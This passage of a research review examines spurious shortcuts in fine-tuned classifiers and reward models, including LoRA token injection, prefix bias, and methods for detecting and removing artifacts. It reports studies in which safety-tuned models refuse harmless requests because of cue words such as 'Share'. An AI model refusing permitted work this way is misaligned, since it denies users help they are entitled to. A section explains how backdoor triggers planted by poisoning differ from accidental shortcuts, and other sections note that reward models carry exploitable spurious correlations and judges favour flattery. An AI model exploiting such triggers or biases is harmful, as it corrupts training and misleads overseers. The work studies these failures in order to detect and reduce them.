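where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank. A *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, of which LoRA changes none. It trains 8,192 new ones at rank 1 and about 524,000 at rank 64. A low rank also limits what training can change, because *BA* responds to only *r* directions in its input.

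### One token in one class

Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class only. They added either a single token to each chosen text (the light version) or tokens amounting to 10% of the text's length (the heavy version). They put the tokens at the start, the end or random places, and trained at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. The models ranged from a Snowflake Arctic model with 22 million weights to Llama-3-8B, with one extra test on a Mistral model with 24 billion. The datasets were IMDB film reviews (two classes), financial texts (three), CommonsenseQA questions (five answer options) and biographies from 28 occupations.

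They define a spurious token by its conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label *y* that remains once you know that a text contains the token *t*:

*H*(*y* | *t*) = −Σ over labels of *p*(*y* | *t*) · log₂ *p*(*y* | *t*).

A token is spurious for a label if the entropy of the label given that token is much lower than for other tokens. With two equally common classes, the entropy is 1 bit for a token that occurs equally often in both and 0 for a token that occurs in only one. For the three-label prefix at a cheating rate of 0.9, it is 0.42 bits, compared with 1.58 for a random prefix.

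A token with low entropy predicts the label, but it may still be relevant to the task. "Unwatchable" may have low entropy in film reviews for a good reason, and Mateos Salles and colleagues accept that some such correlations are meaningful. The dates they inserted don't quite fit the definition either, because a script usually drew a new date between 1900 and 2100 for each text. A model therefore had to learn that dates in general went with the class.

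The clearest result comes from a model trained at rank 64 on IMDB-sized data in which every class 0 text contained one date. The model assigned 24,686 of the 25,000 test reviews to class 0 when a date was added to each. A second model, trained with the date in class 1 instead, assigned 24,488 to class 1. A model trained without dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997. Half of the test reviews belong to each class, so the first model must have mislabelled at least 12,186 of the 12,500 class 1 reviews.

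This training set was extreme because every text in one class contained the date and no text in the other did. In other runs, only a quarter, half or three quarters of the class had a token, but no text from another class ever did. The study varied how common the cue was and how much of it each text contained, but the cue always indicated the correct class. The results therefore cannot show how large models respond to the imperfect prefixes that He and colleagues used.

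### Does it matter that a prefix comes first?

For most comparisons, Mateos Salles and colleagues report a gap: accuracy on a test set with tokens inserted as in training, minus accuracy on the clean test set. Both are balanced accuracies, meaning averages of the accuracy on each class. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for the larger Arctic model (335 million weights) on IMDB, with tokens in half of one class's reviews:

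| | Date at start | Date at end | Date at random place | Country name | HTML tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, rank 1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Light, rank 64 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Heavy, rank 1 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Heavy, rank 64 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The inserted token's position hardly mattered, so a prefix is not special for being first. But the position tests used only Arctic models, which process text in both directions, as BERT does. Position might matter more in a left-to-right model, where a token at the start cannot use the review text that comes after it.

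The study's own figures contradict its conclusion that the type of token doesn't matter. At rank 1, a single date produced a gap about six times as large as a single country name or HTML tag did.

### Does a higher rank help or hurt?

The study's most surprising claim is that a higher rank increased reliance on the token with light injection but seemed to reduce it with heavy injection. With heavy injection, the gap for the smallest Arctic model on IMDB fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

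Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, proposes a theory of this reversal but does not present it as a proof. An inserted token shifts the model's activations in roughly one direction, so a rank of 1 is enough to exploit it. Representing a review's meaning takes many directions, so a higher rank mostly helps the model learn meaning. When the token is sparse, he argues, the token is enough to bring the training loss near its minimum, and extra rank only strengthens the shortcut. When the token is prevalent, it stops contributing to learning early, and the extra rank helps the model learn meaning.

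The theory doesn't match the experiment well. In both versions, half of the texts in the class carried tokens, and only the number of tokens per text differed. A classifier that used only the token would have been right on 75% of the IMDB training reviews, so even in the light version it still had plenty to learn from the text.

A simpler explanation is the ceiling problem, which affects any score based on how much a helpful cue raises accuracy. Only half of one class's test texts have the token, so with *K* classes

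gap = (0.5 / *K*) × (accuracy on those texts with the token − accuracy on them without it).

On IMDB the gap cannot exceed 25 points, and a model reaches that only if it gets every one of these reviews wrong without the token. Dividing a gap by 25 therefore gives the smallest share of them that the model can have got wrong when they were clean:

| Model on IMDB, heavy injection | Gap | Errors without the token, at least |
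|---|---|---|
| Smallest Arctic, rank 1, 500 steps | 20.1 | 81% |
| Smallest Arctic, rank 64, 500 steps | 7.0 | 28% |
| Smallest Arctic, rank 1, 30,000 steps | 5.3 | 21% |
| Smallest Arctic, rank 64, 30,000 steps | 4.3 | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B, rank 1 | 0.95 | 4% |
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | 12.3 | 49% |

At rank 1, the smallest model had barely learned to classify sentiment after 500 steps. Two thirds of the training reviews without a token belonged to the unmarked class, which could also have biased the model against the marked class when there was no token. At higher ranks it became a better classifier, so its gap would have shrunk even if it had still predicted the marked class every time a token appeared. Accuracy tends to rise with rank. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), RoBERTa scored 45% on SNLI at rank 1, 61% at rank 16 and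 67% with full fine-tuning.

These gaps therefore can't show that a high rank protects against heavy injection, though it may. The pattern is also inconsistent, since the gap was larger at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 7 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. On CommonsenseQA, several small models were at the 10-point ceiling whatever their rank.

The claim about light injection holds up better. As the rank rose, the smallest Arctic model's clean accuracy stayed mostly flat, while its accuracy with the token increased sharply. The room for improvement had not grown, so the model must have relied more on the token. But the effect is not general, because the larger Arctic model's gap for single dates fell slightly with rank. Perhaps so few steps of rank-1 training were not enough to learn the harder tokens. In the same model, the gap for country names was 0.7 points with one name and 8.3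 with many, which fits this explanation.

The objection doesn't affect the counts of redirected reviews, since the researchers added the token to reviews of both classes. It also doesn't affect the basic finding that reliance persists after long training, because any clear gap requires some reliance. However, the decrease from 20.1 to 5.3 points over 30,000 steps doesn't show that reliance weakened. The position result still shows that a token at any position can become a shortcut, but the model could follow it more strongly at some positions than at others even when the gaps are equal.

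The figures for large models are the hardest to interpret. Llama-3-8B's gap of about 1 point doesn't show that it ignored the tokens, because a model that followed every token and misclassified 4% of clean reviews would have the same gap. To have a gap of 12.3 points, the Mistral model must have misclassified about half of the marked class's clean reviews. That is very poor for a model of its size and suggests that something else went wrong in its training.

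A related experiment on images has the same weakness. Mateos Salles put a coloured patch on training pictures from one of ten classes and fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. With the patch on 75% of the class, the gap was only 0.3 to 0.4 points, and he concluded that the encoder was fairly robust. But an encoder that assigned every patched picture to that class would also have had a gap of 0.3 points if it recognised 96% of the class without the patch. With the patch on every picture of the class, the gap was 10 points, the maximum possible.

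The results also don't show that LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning. When Mateos Salles and colleagues trained all the weights on IMDB, the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points, and for both models with 3 billion weights they were larger than at any LoRA rank. In *FiLoRA* (2026), removing spurious features changed many predictions with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Attention entropy as a warning sign

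Mateos Salles and colleagues propose a way to notice the problem from inside the model. Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its attention over a text:

−Σ over tokens of *a* · log₂ *a*,

where *a* is the share of attention that a token receives. A head that concentrates on an inserted date should have low entropy. They suggest investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of that for the other.

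They illustrate the rule with four comparisons, in which a review with dates had 87% to 94% of the entropy of a review without dates. All four use the same two reviews and the same head of the smallest Arctic model. If punctuation marks and markup symbols count as separate tokens, the review with dates has about 190 tokens and the one without has about 300. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is about 7.6 bits for 190 tokens and 8.2 for 300, so length alone could produce a ratio of 92%. Adding more dates to the shorter review raised its entropy from 6.6 to 6.9 bits at rank 1, possibly because attention spread over several dates or because the review became longer.

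A fairer test would compare the same review with and without the token. Even then, the entropy would only show where attention goes. Eshuijs and colleagues have stronger evidence for their GPT-2 classifier, because they switched off the heads in question and measured how the predictions changed.

### Can paraphrasing remove the tokens?

Someone who suspects that a training set contains stray tokens could have a language model paraphrase every text to try to remove them. Mateos Salles and colleagues tried this on short film reviews with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, then fine-tuned DistilBERT on the results. Between 3% and 21% of the inserted tokens remained, with HTML tags remaining least often and country names most often. Paraphrasing reduced the share of test reviews mislabeled because of an inserted token from 50.1% to 18.8%.

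Paraphrasing may have worked better than it appears from the 18.8% rate. DistilBERT misclassified about 20% of these reviews even after training on untouched data. If the 18.8% includes reviews that DistilBERT would have got wrong anyway, little or none of that rate is due to the token. The rate also hardly depended on how many tokens survived paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing often fails to remove an inserted token when the token looks as if it belongs in the text. One review called a film an "effective but too-tepid biopic". With "Argentina" inserted, the paraphrase described a biographical film about Argentina. In a second experiment, Mistral-7B kept up to 82% of inserted names and amounts such as "Einstein", "Tokyo" and "$5". Gemma models kept far fewer, but mainly because their paraphrases were incomplete or incoherent.

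The researchers then chose eight combinations in which more than 75% of the tokens survived. They put one token in 70% of the positive training reviews and another in 70% of the negative ones, paraphrased all the reviews, and fine-tuned DistilBERT with LoRA. Adding the token of the opposite class to clean test reviews changed between 62% and 85% of the predictions. Accuracy dropped to between 0% and 3% in most cases, and the model became more confident when its prediction changed. These are selected worst cases, but they measure reliance on the tokens directly. Because the added tokens are misleading, high accuracy on clean reviews doesn't limit how large the measured effect can be.

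Grammar correction tools left between 70% and 95% of the inserted tokens in place, presumably because a name or an amount is not a grammatical error.

### Model size and family

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, compared BERT with three Llama models on cues that included a true prefix. For the prefix, they began each Yelp review with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a country or city. Five-star reviews always got a country, one-star reviews always got a city, and the others got a mixture. Both tests used new place names, the first with the training pattern and the second with the pattern reversed. The table shows how much the models' macro F1 fell from the first test to the second. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight.

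| Cue in Yelp reviews | BERT | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix with country or city | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The word "honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Formal or casual style | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All three Llama models relied on the prefix much less than BERT, but larger Llamas did not consistently do better. Llama-2-13B lost more than Llama-2-7B on every row, although its large loss for "honestly" was not statistically significant. Llama-3-8B was the most robust to the prefix but the least robust to formal style. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may detect subtle cues more easily and so become more susceptible to them.

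These comparisons also confound robustness with skill. Llama-2-7B scored only 0.46 with the prefixes arranged as in training, while BERT scored 0.65, so Llama's small drop in score may partly reflect that it had learned less from the training set overall.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights to write answers rather than choose labels. In one task, the preferred training answers contained an irrelevant date. Raising the share of contaminated examples from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy in some tasks but left it unchanged or slightly higher in others. The larger models seemed more robust overall, but Shuieh and colleagues call this inconclusive.

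Pretraining can affect which cues mislead a model, even when models are similar in size. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, three MNLI cues misled BERT but not RoBERTa, and all three were associated with contradiction.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates the probability of the text given each label and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. Some researchers have suggested, based mainly on image experiments, that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts.

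Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite for text. They compared a small generative network with a discriminative one of nearly equal size on artificial data in which a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network did worse on the groups where the feature was misleading, and more data did not fully fix this. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite film reviews so that most positive ones sounded like young people online and most negative ones like Shakespeare. At a 90/10 split, both BERT and a generative GPT-2 reached about 90% overall accuracy, but on the worst group BERT scored about 27% and GPT-2 close to zero.

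BERT and GPT-2 also differ in other ways, so the small matched networks are better evidence about the cause. Kasa and colleagues explain that a generative classifier has to model everything that goes with a label, including style, while a discriminative one can ignore anything that doesn't help predict the label. A style affects nearly every word, so its influence adds up over the whole text. A short prefix adds only a few words, so the generative classifier's disadvantage might be smaller with prefixes.

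Shortcut learning also depends on how the model produces the label. Kasa and colleagues trained another GPT-2 to predict the whole text followed by its label, then read off the label in one step. This resembles how language models are usually fine-tuned as classifiers. On a dataset of internet comments, this model did much better on the worst group than the purely generative version.

### How an accidental shortcut differs from a backdoor

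A backdoor is a hidden response that someone deliberately plants in a model, for example by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Mateos Salles says that his token injection relies on a similar mechanism, though he does not mean it as a backdoor attack. In both cases, training links an irrelevant feature to a label. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a companion paper, notes that such tokens can come from accidents in the data or from deliberate poisoning.

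Testing on data from another source may reveal an accidental shortcut, but a model with a backdoor can still do well on such data because an attacker has reason to choose a trigger that ordinary texts seldom contain. Knowing how a dataset was collected helps with accidental shortcuts. Dealing with backdoors also requires knowing who could have altered the data.

Adding a date to all 25,000 reviews measures how much harm someone who knew the trigger could do. The harm from an accidental shortcut depends on how often the cue appears with the wrong label in later data, or is missing where the model has learned to rely on it.

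## Where do such shortcuts arise by accident, and how are they found?

The cues in SNLI and MNLI arose by accident, and similar accidents happen in the data that developers use to make language models helpful and safe. One example is the data for reward models, which are classifiers trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *reWordBench* that this training will exploit any spurious correlation the reward model has learned. A shortcut can therefore do more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier.

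### Prefix bias in reward models

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on unmodified public preference data. Much of it came from Reddit forums. Each Reddit example contains a request for help and two of the replies, and the reply with more upvotes counts as the better answer. The researchers put short sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of the answers only after training. They call the resulting shift in the model's preferences prefix bias.

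Their reward model reads a question followed by both answers and gives the whole text a score. It does this twice, once with each answer first. If *S*₁ is the score with answer 1 first and *S*₂ the score with answer 2 first, training treats

1 / (1 + e^(−(*S*₁ − *S*₂)))

as the probability that answer 1 is better. The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds, and the model prefers answer 1 if the difference is positive.

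Auto-influence, the first of their two measures, is a prefix swap on a single answer. The model compares two copies of the same answer, one with prefix *p*₁ and one with prefix *p*₂, and the win rate is the share of answers for which it prefers the first copy:

auto-influence = |win rate of *p*₁ over *p*₂ − 0.5|.

Cross-influence uses two different answers and measures how much the prefixes change the model's accuracy:

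cross-influence = |accuracy with *p*₁ on the better answer and *p*₂ on the worse − accuracy without prefixes|.

Llama 2 7B, trained on a legal advice forum, preferred an answer with "I am a woman." to the identical answer without it 98.8% of the time. "I am a man." beat no sentence 93.0% of the time, and the sentence about a woman beat the one about a man 90.5% of the time. Without any prefixes, the model picked the better answer in 79% of pairs. The prefixes changed that as follows:

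| Before the better answer | Before the worse answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "I am a woman." | −18.0 points |
| Nothing | "I am a man." | −3.7 points |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 points |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 points |
| "I am a woman." | Nothing | +9.0 points |

A win rate near 100% can reflect a weak preference. When the answers are identical, only the prefix can change the score, so a tiny but consistent difference wins every time. For example, "I am a man." won 93% of comparisons against no prefix but lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. The 18-point drop in accuracy is better evidence that the prefix about a woman has a large effect on the score, because there it had to outweigh a difference between two answers.

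#### Is it the identity or the extra sentence?

Every sentence tested on this model beat having no sentence. "I am black." did so 99.4% of the time, "I am hispanic." 94.7% and "I am white." 90.6%. If the model ranked answers higher for some identities and lower for others, at least one of these sentences would probably have ranked below no sentence. The model may therefore rank answers higher in general when they have an extra sentence or open with a personal statement. People on a legal advice forum may well upvote comments that begin "I am a lawyer", for instance.

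The comparison between "woman" and "man" is fairer because both sentences have the same form. It suggests that the identity matters too, but doesn't show how much of the 18 points comes from it. "I am a man." isn't a neutral baseline, since adding any sentence could raise the score while the content of this one lowers it.

Two controls are missing, a sentence about the writer that gives no identity, such as "I am a person.", and a sentence that isn't about the writer, such as "Today is Monday." The win rate of "Today is Monday." over no added sentence would show the effect of adding any sentence. Comparing it with "I am a person." would show what a personal opening adds, and comparing "I am a person." with "I am a woman." would isolate the effect of the stated identity. Each kind of sentence would need several wordings to rule out a quirk of one word. The average log-odds would be more informative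 than win rates, which are already near their maximum.

Wu and colleagues tested reward models by adding text that carries no content, including quotation marks, random web addresses and the phrase "and true is true". Many of the models became less accurate. However, most of these tests changed both answers in the same way, whereas the control here requires adding the text to only one answer.

#### Where the preference came from

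Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven pretrained models. Before training on preferences, the models differed in which words they preferred. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit data, all seven preferred "woman" to "man" and mostly preferred "black" to the other racial labels. This suggests that the training data caused these shared preferences.

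Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where the answers are machine-written, showed the opposite pattern and preferred no prefix to either gender sentence. The training procedure was the same as for the Reddit comments, so the reversal must come from the data. Kumar and colleagues showed that the models relied on the prefix, but did not identify which correlation in the Reddit comments the models had learned.

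A larger model does not clearly help either. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 13B is more resistant than the 7B version, and its average win rates were closer to 50%. But the average effect on accuracy was larger in the 13B model, at 5.8 points versus 5.3 in the 7B model for the gender sentences and 7.7 versus 5.4 for the racial ones.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the identity in the question instead of the answer. A widely used Skywork reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the question mentioned a white or male person. A constant increase for every answer to a question would not affect training, which only compares answers to the same question. But the increase was larger for answers that a language model had written in response to the white and male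 versions, so it was not constant. Demir and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between demographic groups.

Language models used as judges can also react to empty opening phrases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

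Accidental cues can also make a reward model look better than it is. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

### Questions whose opening words led to a refusal

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also teach it to refuse in response to wording that has nothing to do with harm. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a prefix-like cue in VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. More than 80% of the harmless questions in VLGuard began with "what", while every question that began with "share" was harmful and was paired with a refusal.

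Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after fine-tuning on this dataset. It refused 4.48% of harmless test questions in their original wording, but 91.76% when the same questions began with "Share".

Rewording a question to begin with "Share" turns it into a request and may change other words, but two checks suggest that these changes don't explain the refusals. The original LLaVA, which had not had the safety training, refused 0.36% of the questions in either wording. When Chen and colleagues masked "Share" in the reworded questions, the fine-tuned model became less likely to refuse. The training data contained no harmless question that began with "share", just as a cheating rate of 1.0 leaves no counterexamples to the prefix.

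Text-only models form looser associations of the same kind. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. A Llama 3 model refused 4% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though that training included ordinary requests with helpful answers. Rewording the requests to be less and less like the originals lowered the rate to 45%. This shows that harmless wording and subject matter can trigger refusals, but unlike the test with "Share", it doesn't isolate a particular phrase.

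The form of the refusals in the training data also affects how often a model answers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the same harmful requests with different versions of the answers. In one version, each answer opened with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained the reason. Another version kept only the explanation. In one test on the harmless questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% after training with the stock refusal first, 60% after training with it at the end, and 71% after training with the explanation alone.

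Every version used the same requests, so their wording correlated equally with refusal, and only the answers the model had to produce differed. One possible reason for the result is that a stock opening makes the model commit to refusing with its first word, whereas an explanation has to address the particular request. The improvement came with slightly more compliance on one set of harmful requests, where the rate rose from 2% to 6% without the stock refusal. On another set, the rate was 2% after either kind of training.

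### Counting words against labels

A tester who suspects "Share" can replace it and check the result. Knowing what to suspect is harder, in both ordinary language and program code. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies dataset bias as one cause of accidental triggers in code.

The simplest search counts how often each word occurs with each label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gave this search a statistical basis. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single word should be informative about the label by itself. In NLI, "cat" or even "not" should then be equally common under all three labels, because the answer depends on how the words combine. Any word whose frequency differs between labels is an artifact.

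Their test asks whether a departure is too large to be chance. If a word occurs *n* times, a share *p̂* of them with a given label, and the share expected without bias is *p*₀, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

For SNLI, *p*₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words and, after correcting for the number of tests, set the threshold at a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 20 times, 14 of them in contradictions, has a *z* of 3.5 and falls below the threshold, while a word that occurs 10,000 times, 38% of them in contradictions, exceeds it with a *z* of 9.9. Earlier searches ranked words mainly by *p̂* and would have put the rare word first. The new test also found common words with slight biases, such as "for" and "to" in neutral pairs and "there" and "near" in entailed ones.

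#### Why larger datasets contain more artifacts

They modelled the bias of the people who write examples as a habit of rejection. Take a task with two labels and a word that ought to be neutral. Whenever the word turns up with the negative label, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and starts again. Among the examples that remain, the share of the word's occurrences with the positive label is

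1 / (2 − *r*).

With an *r* of 0.2, the share is 55.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share, but *z* grows with the square root of the number of occurrences. It is 1.1 after 100 occurrences, passes 5 after about 2,000, and reaches 11 after 10,000. A larger dataset therefore has more detectable artifacts, even though its writers are no more biased. A random quarter of SNLI had far fewer artifacts than the whole dataset.

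So passing the test is weak evidence of how much damage a cue can do. In the training set of 30,000 pairs described earlier, each prefix occurs about 10,000 times. At a cheating rate of 0.9, its *z* would be about 127. A rate of 0.04 would still give a *z* of 5.7, but the prefix would then favour its label by only 1.13 to 1, which would change only the closest decisions.

#### Do classifiers use these words?

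Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned classifiers single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. A classifier trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points.

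These classifiers had evidently learned something from the words, but a one-word input is very different from a normal sentence pair. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may treat the same word differently in context. A preference that appears when the word is the only evidence might disappear when the classifier has two full sentences to compare.

The definition is also stricter than most people need. "Amazing" is an artifact in film reviews under this definition, because it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. The test cannot determine whether a classifier should ignore such a word, because that depends on what people want from the classifier. The same is true of the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews.

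### UNMASK: from a pattern to a test of its use

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK (August 2026) to close the gap between finding a correlation and showing that a classifier uses it. It also looks for patterns more complicated than single words. For MNLI, it worked in the following steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*". This produced 625 candidates.
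2. **Clean up.** Other checks remove duplicates, repair faulty code, and merge similar patterns that occur in mostly the same examples. This left 172.
3. **Count.** The code runs on 5,000 examples, and a statistical test looks for patterns that go with a label. A pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on another. The ten best-scoring patterns went on to the next step.
4. **Screen.** Among examples where the pattern is present but the true label disagrees with it, does the classifier choose the pattern's label unusually often?
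5. **Edit.** The last step is the editing test described earlier, in which GPT-4o removes the pattern and the classifier's probability for the associated label has to fall significantly, here by more than 3 points on average. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the true label still holds.

When a pattern is written as code, the same line can count it across the whole dataset and check whether an edit removed it. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

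The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs | Average fall after editing | BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 39% | 13.2 points | Used / used |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 32% | 7.9 points | Used / used |
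| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9% | 11.1 points | Used / used |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4% | 6.8 points | Used / not shown |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1% | 7.4 points | Not shown / not shown |

UNMASK found word overlap and negation without human guidance. Earlier research had already established both as shortcuts, which suggests that the method can detect real ones.

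#### A correlation in the data does not prove use

Ravuru and Srivastava draw this lesson from the last row, where the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the editing test on both models. This failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average fall was 7.4 points, well over the minimum of 3 and about the same as for negation, which passed. At the reported frequency, 5,000 examples would contain only about 20 pairs with this pattern. If the edited pairs came from that sample, there may have been too few to reach significance.

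The three contradiction patterns that misled BERT but not RoBERTa, including the one in the fourth row, are a better example because both models trained on the same data. Removing these patterns lowered RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points, and the confidence intervals included zero in all three training runs.

A pattern can accompany a classifier's mistakes without causing them. In the screening step, RoBERTa chose the label associated with each of the ten patterns unusually often when the pattern was present and that label was wrong. For four of the ten, the editing test did not confirm that the pattern was responsible. Pairs that share one surface pattern with contradictions probably resemble them in other ways too.

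#### Where the method falls short

On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found that words such as "stupid" and "superb" correlated strongly with the label. The editing test covered 13 of these patterns and found that BERT used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right outcome because such words express the sentiment the task is about, and they conclude that the model had learned to ignore the patterns. That conclusion seems too strong. A review usually contains many signs of its sentiment, so removing one kind of word while keeping the review negative may leave plenty of evidence. If the classifier was already nearly certain, the edit would have barely changed its predicted probability even if it did use the word.

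The results for detecting toxic internet comments also count against their explanation. UNMASK's list of ten spurious patterns for this task included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest fall for any pattern. But insults express toxicity just as "superb" expresses praise. The editing test can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but it can't show that the classifier should ignore it.

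The other patterns for these comments were more useful. Six contained words for religions, races or sexual orientations. Together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female". A search for the single words most strongly linked to a label returned ten insults and none of the eight groups.

UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, such as a fixed prefix. Topics and writing styles are harder to capture this way, so an empty result is hard to interpret. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first steps on six kinds of preference data for reward models, one kind yielded no patterns from 95 candidates. That data might have had no such cues, or its cues might not have been expressible in code. In the mathematics data, answers that opened like a teacher's explanation tended to be the preferred ones. Ravuru and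 Srivastava did not test a reward model on these patterns, so it is unknown whether any model uses that opening.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and kept the explanations that passed a test with altered answers. This produced six possible shortcuts, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

#### Correcting for the rewriting itself

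When a language model edits a text to change the pattern under test, it changes other things too. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem by rewriting twice. In their study of jargon, a language model rewrites an answer to add jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. The reward model compares only the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of machine rewriting should be present in both.

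They used this method to compare reward models with people, and traced the differences back to the training data. When only one of two training answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges about jargon more than half the time. Lists were more strongly linked to the preferred answer in training, at 65.5%, but the disagreement was only about 15% because people liked the lists too. Ranking the cues by their correlation with the label would therefore have put jargon below lists, although jargon was the more serious problem.

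## What reduces a classifier's reliance on a prefix?

Someone who knows about a spurious prefix can delete it from the training data or replace it with a random one. On the Indicator version of MNLI, training with random digits raised the shifted accuracy of Clark and colleagues' network from 69.4% to 78.9%. Most natural cues are harder to remove because they carry part of the meaning, so researchers have looked for methods that don't change the texts. An inserted prefix is a good test of these methods because training with random prefixes shows roughly what score a fully effective method would reach.

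### Training against a model that sees only the cue

He and colleagues and Clark and colleagues proposed the same basic method in 2019. It starts with a bias-only model, a simple classifier that sees only the suspected cue, such as the first word of the hypothesis. The experimenter trains this model, freezes it, and then trains the main classifier so that the two answer jointly. If *b*(*y*) is the probability that the bias-only model gives to label *y*, and *m*(*y*) is the main classifier's probability, then

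joint(*y*) = *b*(*y*) · *m*(*y*) / Σ over labels *k* of *b*(*k*) · *m*(*k*).

A product of experts combines the predictions of the main classifier and a frozen bias-only model. Training lowers the loss of this joint prediction but adjusts only the main classifier, which then works alone at test time. He et al. call their procedure residual fitting because the main classifier learns what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. The best classifier for biased data multiplies the odds from the text by the odds from the cue. The frozen model already supplies the odds from the cue, so the main classifier only has to supply the odds from the text.

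Take a cheating rate of 0.9 and a prefix that names entailment. The bias-only model gives entailment 93.3% and the other two labels 3.3% each. An untrained main classifier gives each label a third, so the joint prediction is the same as the bias-only model's. The gradient on the true label's score is one minus that label's probability:

| True label | Gradient in ordinary training | Gradient with the bias-only model |
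|---|---|---|
| Entailment (prefix right) | 1 − 0.333 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.933 = 0.07 |
| Contradiction (prefix wrong) | 1 − 0.333 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.033 = 0.97 |

An example that can be classified correctly from its prefix alone has only a tenth of its usual effect on the main classifier, while a counterexample has about 1.5 times its usual effect.

The same numbers show why the main classifier doesn't learn the prefix. Consider the weight that links this prefix to "entailment". When the prefix is right, the example pushes the weight up by 0.067, and when it is wrong, the example pushes it down by 0.933. The average push is

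0.933 × 0.067 − 0.067 × 0.933 = 0.

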